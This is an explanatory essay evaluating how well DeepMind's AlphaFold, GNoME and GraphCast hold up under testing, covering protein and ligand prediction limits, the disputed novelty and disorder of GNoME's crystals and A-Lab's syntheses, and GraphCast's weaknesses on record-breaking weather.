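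Some proteins switch between several shapes as they work, but AlphaFold usually predicts only one. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 round of CASP had ten targets, some containing DNA or RNA, with more than one distinct shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but entrants accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one target.

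Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold can find a protein's second shape if that shape was missing from its training data. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, by Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, argues that its successes on fold-switching proteins, one group with a second shape, come from memorized structures. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) cites that work and several similar studies.

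Mutations are another weak point. Changing one residue can destroy a protein but hardly changes the alignment, so AlphaFold may predict almost the same shape. Nielsen found the evidence mixed in 2023, with good results for some kinds of mutation and bad results for others. In the 2022 round of CASP, several teams correctly predicted a large rearrangement caused by a single mutation. DeepMind has since built separate systems, AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome, to assess which mutations cause disease.

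### Reading a prediction

Suppose a hypothetical protein has 400 residues and two domains, which are parts of the chain that fold more or less independently. A biologist wants to know whether a drug could bind to a pocket in the second domain.

| Part of the protein | AlphaFold's scores | What the biologist can assume |
|---|---|---|
| Residues 1–150, first domain | pLDDT 95, PAE 2 Å within the domain | The backbone is mostly right |
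| Residues 151–190, linker | pLDDT 40 | The shape shown means little, and the linker may be flexible |
| Residues 191–350, second domain | pLDDT 92, PAE 3 Å within the domain | The backbone is mostly right |
| Residues 351–400, tail | pLDDT 35 | The tail may be disordered |
| Position of one domain relative to the other | PAE 25 Å between the domains | Unknown, even if the picture shows them touching |

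The biologist can use the prediction to identify the protein's family, decide where to cut the chain for an experiment, or get a starting model for X-ray data. The biologist should ignore any groove that appears between the two domains, because the high PAE means that AlphaFold's prediction of how the domains fit together is unreliable.

The pocket is harder to judge. At the error rate in the table of experimental results, about 31 of the 310 residues in the two domains will be more than 2 Å out of place, and the biologist cannot tell which from the scores. If eight side chains line the pocket and each independently has a 7% chance of being wrong, the chance that all eight are right is 0.93^8, or 56%. If each has a 20% chance of being wrong, it is 17%. The biologist can design an experiment around the predicted pocket, but should not choose a drug based on it.

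Terwilliger and colleagues found a stretch of six residues in a coral enzyme where AlphaFold's predicted backbone did not match the experimental map, even though its confidence was very high. AlphaFold 2's predictions also leave out anything it was not given, such as a metal ion, a drug or a partner protein that changes the shape.

### AlphaFold 3 and drug-like molecules

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3 in 2024 to deal with some of these gaps. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaFold* that it predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands, the small molecules that include most drugs. It produces structures by diffusion, the method behind many image generators, starting with atoms in random positions and removing the randomness step by step.

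AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 Å of their true positions on PoseBusters, a standard set of test cases, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. Users who already knew the binding pocket could raise this to 93.2%.

But a new structure can be very similar to an old one. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) scored each test case from 0 to 100 on its similarity to the training data. A case scores high only if a training structure has a similar pocket with a ligand positioned similarly inside it. They found that 87% of the PoseBusters cases scored above 50.

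Škrinjar and colleagues then built a larger test called Runs N' Poses, with 2,600 complexes released after the models' training data ended in September 2021. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, all did well on complexes like those in the training data and much worse on unfamiliar ones. They concluded that the models "largely memorize ligand poses".

Two comparisons support that conclusion. The first used docking software, an older kind of program that uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a given protein structure. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave it the true shape of the protein and its pocket, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones are not physically harder. The second used a simple method that found the most similar training complex and copied the ligand's position from it. On familiar complexes, this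 method came close to AlphaFold 3. It needed the right answer to choose which complex to copy, so it can't replace AlphaFold 3 in practice, but it shows how much of AlphaFold 3's accuracy copying could explain.

More data has not solved the problem so far. Boltz-2 was trained on nearly two more years of structures than Boltz-1, including over 25,000 new archive entries, but was no better on unfamiliar complexes. The models find the right pocket fairly reliably, but they make mistakes in how an unfamiliar ligand sits in it. They do somewhat better with common biological molecules, which appear in many different training structures, so training on much broader data might help.

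In 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tested models by changing the residues in a binding pocket so that the ligand should no longer fit, or so that electrical forces should push it out. The models often left the ligand where it was, though they sometimes moved it partly out of the pocket. A chemist who relied on them to predict how a mutation causes drug resistance could easily get the wrong answer.

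The best evidence in AlphaFold's favor comes from a real drug project. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested predictions against unpublished crystal structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. Of the 551 ligands, 489 had structures clear enough to use. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their experimental positions, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program. AlphaFold 3 was no less accurate on ligands that were chemically unlike anything known to bind Mac1 when its training data ended.

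This result is hard to explain if the models can only repeat known ligands. But it concerns one pocket, and up to 326 earlier Mac1 structures from the same project were public before the models' training cutoff. Kim and colleagues also measured similarity by chemical structure, and Škrinjar and colleagues had found that such measures miss similarities between ligands that differ in structure but bind in a pocket in much the same way. AlphaFold 3 may have learned where molecules tend to bind in Mac1 and applied that to new ones. That would be real generalisation and useful in a drug project, but it would not help much with a new kind of pocket.

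Some ligands make a loop of Mac1 swing open by about 8 Å. Kim and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 missed this movement in all 20 cases, though it usually still put the ligand in roughly the right place.

In the 2024 CASP results, AlphaFold 3 had a median ligand error of just over 1 Å on well-known drug targets and easily beat a traditional docking program, but it also had many large failures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that a chemist choosing which compound to make next would want an error below 1 Å. Entrants did badly at predicting how tightly ligands bind, which matters at least as much for a drug. Their best ranking of the compounds scored 0.42 for agreement with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

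Deep learning was even less successful with RNA, where it did no better than older methods and usually failed unless a similar structure was already known. The structures of antibodies bound to their targets were also difficult to predict. An antibody and its target share no evolutionary history, so a sequence alignment gives few hints about where they touch.

*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) used the Runs N' Poses predictions, which include 25 attempts at each complex, and found that a prediction is more likely to be right when a model's attempts agree with one another. This gives users another way to spot failures. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua that a Chinese team took first place in several categories at the CASP round held in Rome in late 2026. The team did so by running several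 prediction programs and selecting the best result. DeepMind no longer has the largest collection of predictions. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, described a bigger open collection made with a model called ESMFold2.

### How much of the folding problem AlphaFold solved

In a 2020 headline, DeepMind called AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". It was more careful in the text of the announcement, where it listed protein complexes, drug molecules and the exact positions of side chains as things still to learn about. Five years later, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that AlphaFold 2 had solved "the protein structure prediction problem", a narrower claim than solving protein folding.

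The narrower claim has held up well for single protein chains that have a stable shape and enough known relatives. In the 2024 round of CASP, the best predictions for single proteins were hardly more accurate than in 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is because most of them already match the experiments as closely as the experiments allow. Large proteins are the main exception. Terwilliger and colleagues found that predictions are worse than crystal structures, but they tested ordinary AlphaFold 2 predictions and included the side chains, whereas the CASP figures are based on the backbone of the best entry from any team. A prediction can therefore have an excellent backbone and still have the wrong details in a drug pocket.

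AlphaFold does not explain how proteins fold. The intermediate shapes it produces are steps in a calculation, and many are physically impossible because all the residues start at one point and the chain can break. AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins in other species, which play no part in how a real protein folds. Nielsen points out that a network with 93 million learned parameters is not a theory in the usual sense, and that nobody yet knows whether simple principles of protein structure could be extracted from it.

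Lupas and colleagues consider it a matter of semantics whether a solution to the protein folding problem has to include understanding. In their view, AlphaFold 2 solved the basic problem of predicting structure from sequence for most proteins, but the full folding problem also includes the path a chain takes as it folds, how it moves, and what it binds to.

AlphaFold's progress on the basic problem is enough to support the existence claim. In a blind test against more than a hundred other entries, this narrow system made a large advance on a question biologists had worked on for fifty years. One of its predictions was good enough to solve a structure that the protein's discoverers had been unable to determine for almost a decade.

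## Testing whether GNoME's crystals are new, real and useful

AlphaFold was easy to test because laboratories had already determined the protein structures it was tested on. But nobody has made most of the crystals GNoME proposes, so DeepMind judged them mainly by a calculated energy. That energy is a proxy for what a chemist wants to know, which is whether anyone can make the crystal and what it would be good for.

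In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experienced materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) proposed a fuller test. They wrote that a worthwhile prediction should be novel (more than a trivial extension of known compounds) and credible (chemists could make it), and should show some evidence of utility. They looked through parts of GNoME's list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

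### Crystals and the convex hull

A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. In table salt, for example, sodium and chlorine alternate in all three directions. GNoME deals only with inorganic crystals, which include semiconductors and many battery materials. To specify a crystal, a chemist gives both its composition and its structure, since the same atoms can form different patterns, as carbon does in diamond and graphite.

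Density functional theory (DFT) is a method for estimating the energy of an arrangement of atoms by approximating how its electrons behave. The lower the energy, the more stable the arrangement. DFT is slow, and according to a 2025 feature in *Nature*, most academic laboratories can run it on a handful of compounds but lack the resources to run it on millions.

A compound is stable only if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by separating into other compounds. The convex hull is the lowest energy that a crystal or mixture of crystals can reach at each composition. For two elements, it looks like a string pulled tight underneath the points on a graph of energy against composition.

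Take two made-up elements, A and B. Pure A has an energy of 0 by convention, and the known compound AB has an energy of −400 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). Someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead split into pure A (two atoms) and AB (two atoms), with an average energy of (2 × 0 + 2 × −400) / 4 = −200 meV per atom. A₃B is therefore stable only if its energy is below −200 meV per atom.

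GNoME's final networks predict energies with an average error of 11 meV per atom, so the size of the margin matters.

| Predicted energy of A₃B | Compared with the −200 mixture | What DFT will probably find |
|---|---|---|
| −240 | 40 below | Stable |
| −205 | 5 below | Uncertain, with about a 64% chance of being stable |
| −190 | 10 above | Probably unstable |

The 64% figure is based on the assumption that the errors follow a bell curve. The real chance would be lower, because a search through a huge number of candidates tends to select those whose energy the network has underestimated.

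Even a perfect DFT calculation would not determine whether a crystal can exist. Diamond, for example, is long-lasting even though graphite has a lower energy, which puts diamond above the hull. DFT can also be badly wrong. It places LaMnO₃, an oxide that chemists have made many times, 120 meV per atom above the hull.

### How GNoME searches

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a loop with four steps:

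1. **Generate candidates.** The main method takes a known crystal and swaps some of its elements for similar ones. It can also replace only part of an element, such as half the titanium atoms. A second method starts from a chemical formula alone. If a network rates the formula as promising, another program tries 100 random arrangements of its atoms.
2. **Predict their energies.** A graph network represents each atom as a point and links it to every atom within 4 Å. The points exchange information with their neighbours several times, and the network then outputs the crystal's energy. Ten networks make separate predictions, and their disagreement shows how uncertain the result is.
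3. **Check the best candidates with DFT.**
4. **Retrain.** The DFT results become new training data, and the stable crystals become starting points for more substitutions.

DeepMind trained the first network on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations. The network's average error was 21 meV per atom. DeepMind ran the loop six times, using substitution methods to generate more than a billion candidates.

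The hit rate is the share of checked candidates that DFT finds to be stable. It rose from under 6% to over 80% for candidates with a proposed structure, and from under 3% to 33% for those that started as formulas. For candidates with a proposed structure, this cut the number of DFT checks needed to find one stable crystal from about 17 to about 1.25 on average. This is GNoME's most solid achievement, and a large one for anyone who searches with DFT. But the hit rate measures agreement with DFT, so it can't show that DFT is right about the crystals.

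The loop found 2.2 million structures below the hull of previously known materials. Only 381,000 of them are on the updated hull, because the new structures are also compared with one another. If GNoME finds one form of A₃B at −230 and another at −250, both are below the old mixture at −200 and count towards the 2.2 million, but only the second can count towards the 381,000. Merchant and colleagues put the earlier total of stable crystals at 48,000. They also warn that later discoveries could push GNoME's crystals off the hull, just as GNoME displaced at least 5,000 older entries.

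The GNoME team rechecked some results with a more accurate version of DFT. About 84% of the crystals with two or three elements stayed stable, as did 87% of the tested crystals with four. The figure for the Materials Project's entries was 90%, so errors in the less accurate version had not inflated GNoME's results much.

DeepMind claimed more in its publicity than this evidence supports. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023), Merchant and Cubuk wrote that GNoME had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity", although nobody had tested whether the crystals were viable in any technology. They also equated the 2.2 million structures with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. That figure seems to be based on earlier computer searches, which had found 28,000 stable materials in about a decade. At that rate of 2,800 a year, finding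 2.2 million would take 786 years. The comparison is therefore with earlier predictions, not with crystals made in laboratories. Using the 381,000 instead of the 2.2 million would give 136 years.

### Are the crystals new?

Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 in GNoME's stable list. For each of the ten, they found a known crystal with a matching structure, usually one with higher symmetry. One entry, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, probably has the same structure as Zr₄Ir₂N, which chemists have known since the 1960s. Hafnium (Hf) and zirconium (Zr) are so alike chemically that they would almost certainly share the same positions in a real crystal, and niobium (Nb) would probably join them.

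A compound can be new even if its structure matches a known one. Many different compounds share the structure of table salt, and Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that GNoME had found a plausible new composition in one complex family of alloys. Their sample of ten entries is also small. If a quarter of the list had entirely new structures, a sample of that size would still have about a 6% chance of including none of them.

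Still, their result is hard to reconcile with Merchant and colleagues' claim that GNoME had found 45,500 new structural patterns, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project. The discrepancy may arise partly because a program counts a pattern as new when hafnium and zirconium occupy separate positions, while a chemist sees the old pattern with two interchangeable metals.

Vitaliy Kurlin and fellow mathematicians at the University of Liverpool searched the whole list for repeated entries. *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (December 2025), an article in the chemistry magazine C&EN, reported that they found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates, 43 triplets and one quadruplet. They also found that more than 10% of the stable crystals may be near duplicates of existing ones, often with just an atom or two replaced. C&EN reported that the GNoME paper was facing calls for retraction.

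In *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases*, Anosova defines exact duplicates as entries whose numerical data are identical after rounding to a few decimal places. Daniel Widdowson, who worked with Kurlin, told C&EN that such entries are hard to justify, because replacing an atom should change the spacing of its neighbours at least slightly once a program recalculates the structure.

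The exact duplicates add only about 1,300 surplus entries, or 0.3% of the list, so they suggest poor checking but barely affect the total. The near duplicates matter more because there are over 38,000 of them, though replacing one element can sometimes greatly change a material's properties. Removing both groups would still leave most of the list. The problem with hafnium and zirconium is a bigger threat to the list's novelty. It affects far more entries and also bears on whether the crystals can exist.

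### Can the crystals exist as predicted?

The best evidence that GNoME's crystals are real is that other researchers independently made 736 of its stable ones. DeepMind generated its candidates from databases as they stood in 2021, and Merchant and colleagues later found the 736 matches by searching a database of experimental structures. This is close to a blind test, and a DeepMind spokesperson pointed to it when *Nature* asked about the criticisms.

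Merchant and colleagues also looked at 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added since the 2021 snapshot. GNoME's list contained 2,202 of them, and the structure matched for 91% of those. These are good results, but they don't give a success rate for the whole list. The 736 crystals are 0.2% of it, and chemists have never tried to make most of the rest. Chemists also tend to try compounds that look easy to make, so GNoME's success rate may be higher among the crystals they have made than across the whole list.

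Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, estimated how many GNoME candidates chemists could make. They trained a model on structures that laboratories had already produced, then applied it to 554,054 GNoME candidates. It classified 92,310 of them, or 17%, as possible to make. The true share could be well above 17%, because the paper lists 17 GNoME candidates that match crystals already made, and the model wrongly rejected six of them.

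#### Order and disorder

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, with metal and oxygen atoms alternating, and they mix in any proportion. A mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom has the formula Mg₃NiO₄, but the formula doesn't specify which of the metal positions the nickel atoms occupy.

A standard DFT calculation needs a definite atom in every position, so a database entry for Mg₃NiO₄ puts nickel in a quarter of the metal positions, in a repeating pattern. In the laboratory, the two metals usually mix at random, so each metal position has a 75% chance of holding magnesium and a 25% chance of holding nickel. Chemists call the repeating arrangement ordered and the random one disordered.

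Heat favours disorder because there are far more random arrangements than regular ones. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (Peng and Zhong, 2026) gives the standard formula for the entropy of mixing when all the arrangements have the same energy. The entropy per mixed position is −*k*(*x* ln *x* + *y* ln *y*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *x* and *y* are the shares of the two metals. For shares of 0.75 and 0.25, this is 0.56*k*.

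Multiplying this by a temperature of 1,000 °C (1,273 K) gives disorder an energy advantage of 62 meV per metal atom. Half the atoms are oxygen, so the advantage is 31 meV per atom of the crystal. To be favoured at that temperature, the ordered arrangement would need an energy at least that much lower. GNoME's DFT calculations omit this advantage because they describe crystals at absolute zero, where it vanishes. The omitted 31 meV is almost three times the average error of GNoME's networks. Order may become favourable as the material cools, but by then the atoms may be moving too slowly to rearrange.

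Cheetham and Seshadri saw signs of this problem throughout GNoME's list. Many entries give separate positions to lanthanide metals, such as terbium and samarium, which are so similar that they almost never separate. This ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry, so they compared the symmetries of all 384,870 entries with those of known crystals. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and they account for about a third of the entries. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of those crystals. This comparison is stronger evidence than their sample of ten because it covers the whole list.

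Konstantin Jakob, Johannes Margraf and colleagues then estimated how common the problem was. They trained a model on experimentally determined structures to recognise when similar elements swap places. According to *Nature*, the model predicted that 80–84% of GNoME's roughly 380,000 stable compounds would be disordered in real life.

Chemists might still make disordered materials with the compositions of these 80–84% of compounds, but the materials could already be known, and their properties could differ from those of the ordered crystals. Margraf pointed out that ignoring disorder can also hide useful materials, since some properties arise from the disorder itself. The estimate comes from another model, and nobody has tested it by making a random sample of the compounds. If the estimate is right, between 61,000 and 76,000 ordered crystals would be left, still more than the 48,000 stable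 crystals known before. But some of these will fail for other reasons. One entry that Cheetham and Seshadri examined, TbSmF₃₀, contains so much fluorine that much of it sits in the crystal as separate F₂ molecules, which they had never seen in a known fluoride.

### A-Lab and the 41 compounds

On the same day as GNoME's paper, *Nature* published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), which seemed to show that robots could turn such predictions into real materials. The paper originally reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

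A-Lab's software proposes up to five recipes for a target, based on thousands of published ones. Robots mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and grind up the product. An X-ray machine then measures the angles at which the powder scatters X-rays. Each type of crystal produces a characteristic pattern of peaks, which neural networks use to identify the crystals present. If the target makes up half the product or less, another program proposes a new recipe.

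Szymanski and colleagues took A-Lab's targets from the Materials Project, not from GNoME's list of 381,000 crystals, and cross-checked their stability against DeepMind's data. They left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, as well as compounds that would react with air, and chose only targets whose ingredients were easy to get. A-Lab's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how many of GNoME's crystals a laboratory could make.

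Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon doubted the results. He went through the data with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others, and they published their conclusions in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They believed that A-Lab had made no new materials, and they found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes.

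| Problem found by Leeman and colleagues | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very badly | 18 |
| The structure compared with the data was not the one originally predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound itself was already known | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the 36. If its metals were ordered, its X-ray pattern would have extra peaks, including one at about 21 degrees, but those peaks were missing. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the product was a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, which chemists have studied for many years.

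Five other products were oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal. Researchers had described versions of them with disordered metal atoms in the 1980s. For some of these products, the X-ray data could not have shown whether the metal atoms were ordered, because elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony, scatter X-rays almost equally.

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, rejected the criticism and told *Nature* that A-Lab had made the claimed compounds without having any recipes for them. Ceder added that researchers normally count an experiment as a success when it produces a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound.

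In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged that readers could have misunderstood "new", which they had meant as new to A-Lab's prediction software and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, leaving 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40, while the other four were inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

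In their correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the point about novelty, noting in the revised paper that earlier experiments had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. They defend the identifications, saying that in all 36 cases they could explain the X-ray pattern only by including the target. But they count partly disordered versions as successes, while Leeman and colleagues were asking whether the predicted ordered crystal was there. All 36 identifications could therefore be right if disordered versions count, even if few or none of the predicted ordered crystals were made.

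A-Lab is still a real advance in automation. It found working recipes for 63% of its targets with little human help, even if other chemists had made many of them before. Its results were also a useful check on calculated stability as a proxy. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between a target's calculated stability and whether A-Lab managed to make it, though all the targets were on or very near the hull. Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 failures. In another, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, the oxide that DFT wrongly rates as highly unstable.

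Disorder was also a problem for Microsoft's MatterGen. MatterGen generates crystals with properties that the user asks for, so it needs far fewer candidates than GNoME. To show that it worked, researchers used it to design an ordered compound, TaCr₂O₆, and then made the compound in a laboratory. The product was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing the same positions, and researchers who later analyzed its structure disputed that it was new.

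### Are the crystals useful?

Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 entries on GNoME's list that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium. These elements are radioactive and extremely scarce. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which are also highly radioactive. Together they make up 11% of the list. Users can easily filter out all these entries, as the A-Lab researchers did with their own targets, so the entries inflate the headline figure more than they harm the database.

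It is harder to tell which of the other crystals would be useful. Merchant and colleagues used computer filters to pick out 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, which might replace the flammable liquid in batteries, and about 52,000 layered compounds, a class that includes graphite. Cheetham and Seshadri found the lithium conductors encouraging but doubted that they would work in a battery. Many contain elements such as tellurium or iodine. Lithium moves easily through these compounds, but they tend to break down at a battery's voltage. Oxides and fluorides withstand the voltage better, but lithium moves through them less easily.

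The DFT calculations may be more useful than the list of crystals. DeepMind used them to train a fast substitute for DFT that simulates how atoms move, and tested it on 623 compositions that were not in its training data. It got steadily better at picking out the best ion conductors as it was trained on more data. A simulator like this can be valuable even if most of the crystals it was trained on are disordered or already known.

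Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead researchers, has since left DeepMind to co-found a materials company. Cubuk accepted in *Nature* that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered, and said GNoME's main purpose is to point researchers towards compounds worth studying further. The list is reasonable to use this way, but this is a much smaller claim than the original paper's "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity", which annoyed Cheetham.

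How much GNoME's predictions help depends on how quickly laboratories can make and test the crystals. A-Lab tried 353 recipes to make its 36 compounds. At its pace of 57 targets in 17 days, it would need about 310 years to try making all 381,000 of GNoME's crystals, and it would still have to measure each one's properties. Better filters could shorten the list. But evidence that AI speeds up a whole materials laboratory is thin, and the best-known study to report such an effect has been withdrawn.

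DeepMind has given one example of chemists using GNoME's predictions. Its spokesperson told *Nature* that the structures had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds, which might be of interest for optoelectronics and energy storage.

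## Testing GraphCast's forecasts against the weather

Forecasts are much easier to check than the crystals GNoME predicted, because they can be compared with the actual weather within days. A forecast issued in advance is also a blind test. DeepMind first tested GraphCast on past weather. Since 2025, weather centres have run GraphCast's successors and rivals every day alongside their older models.

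### How physics-based forecasting works

A forecast begins with observations from satellites, weather balloons, aircraft and ground stations. These leave large gaps, so weather centres combine them with the latest short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation. A computer adjusts the forecast to fit the new observations, allowing for the likely errors in both. The result, called an analysis, is a complete estimate of the atmosphere's current state on a three-dimensional grid.

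The computer then uses the equations for moving air, heat and moisture to calculate how each value will change over a short interval, and repeats this until the forecast ends. The German model ICON uses steps of 36 seconds when its grid points are about 20 km apart and 4.5 seconds when they are 2.5 km apart, according to Selz and Craig's *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). Most grids are too coarse to show individual storm clouds, so models estimate the effects of clouds with simplified formulas.

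The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long produced two main kinds of physics-based forecast. HRES is a single high-resolution forecast, and running it ten days ahead takes about an hour on a supercomputer. The ensemble is about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states. If a storm appears in the same place in all of them, forecasters can be fairly confident in that prediction.

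ECMWF has also reconstructed past weather by applying one version of its model and assimilation system to decades of observations. GraphCast was trained on one such reconstruction, or reanalysis, called ERA5, which gives the state of the whole atmosphere for every hour since 1959.

### How GraphCast works

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that takes in two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one from six hours earlier. Each state covers the globe with about a million grid points, roughly 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 227 values, such as the temperature near the ground and the wind at 37 levels of the atmosphere.

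The network produces a forecast in four steps:

1. **Encode.** It transfers the information from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 points. To build the mesh, the researchers took a solid with 20 triangular faces and divided every triangle into four, six times over. They kept the links from every stage, so some links join close neighbours and others cross thousands of kilometres.
2. **Process.** The mesh points exchange information along these links 16 times. The long links let a distant weather system affect the result within a few exchanges.
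3. **Decode.** The network transfers the result back to the grid as a predicted change over the next six hours.
4. **Repeat.** The new state becomes an input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

GraphCast contains no equations of physics. Lam and colleagues trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 by comparing its predictions with the ERA5 data for the same times. They first scored it on a single six-hour step, then on up to 12 steps in a row so that it would learn to limit the build-up of errors. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU chips.

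### The comparison with HRES

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on weather from 2018, which they had kept out of the training data. The comparison covered 1,380 targets, made up of 69 combinations of variable and altitude at each of 20 lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made). The main measure was root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of the targets. HRES did better mostly in the stratosphere. When the two highest altitudes were excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets.

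HRES was a strong baseline because it was the world's leading single-forecast system. ERA5's states for midnight and noon use observations made up to nine hours later, so starting from them would have given GraphCast information about the weather it was supposed to predict. To limit this data leakage, the researchers started its forecasts at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 and HRES both use observations from only the next three hours. They left rainfall out of the comparison because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases.

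GraphCast made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU, using far less computation than HRES. But HRES produces more detailed forecasts, with a grid spacing of 0.1 degrees and 137 vertical levels, compared with 0.25 degrees and 37 levels for GraphCast.

The researchers also tested GraphCast on dangerous weather. It predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones (called hurricanes in the Atlantic) better than HRES from 18 hours to almost five days ahead. GraphCast also predicted unusually hot weather, in the top 2% for the place and time of year, better than HRES at five and ten days ahead, but HRES was better at 12 hours.

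### Why squared error rewards blurred forecasts

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit or miss a town. If it hits, the wind will blow at 30 metres per second, and if it misses, at 10.

| Forecast wind | Squared error if the storm hits | Squared error if it misses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| 10 | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The forecast of 20 has the best average score, even though the wind will not be 20. If the town issues warnings for winds above 25, this forecast won't trigger one. In general, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the storm had a one-in-ten chance of hitting, the best-scoring forecast would be 12.

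A network trained on squared error therefore learns to blur its forecasts when it is uncertain, and GraphCast's forecasts do get blurrier at longer lead times. HRES doesn't blur, because it calculates one physically possible sequence of weather. To find out how much blurring had helped GraphCast, Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts by whatever amount gave each the lowest error. GraphCast was still better on 88.0% of the targets, so blurring explains very little of its overall lead. But blurring could still be a serious weakness in forecasts of extreme weather.

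### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. For each place and calendar month, they looked for values in 2020 that broke the record for 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring grid points, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

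GraphCast beat HRES on the year's weather as a whole, but HRES beat all three AI models on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each place had a "(soft) cap" on its forecast. The results for 2018 were similar.

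Testing only on days when a record was broken could favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. HRES also forecast about the right number of records, apart from slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Ordinary tests make it hard to tell whether a network can forecast a kind of event missing from its training data, because the data usually includes something similar. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, therefore removed the strongest storms from the training data of FourCastNet, another AI weather model. They deleted every state in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed almost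 all cyclones of categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained one version on the full data and another on data with the same number of states removed but all the strong storms kept.

They then tested all the versions on 20 category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm, and in ERA5 the central pressure of all these storms fell below 970 hPa. The two comparison versions forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well. The pressures forecast by the version without strong storms barely got below 980 hPa, though it forecast ordinary weather and the storms' tracks just as well. It forecast that Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, would at first weaken.

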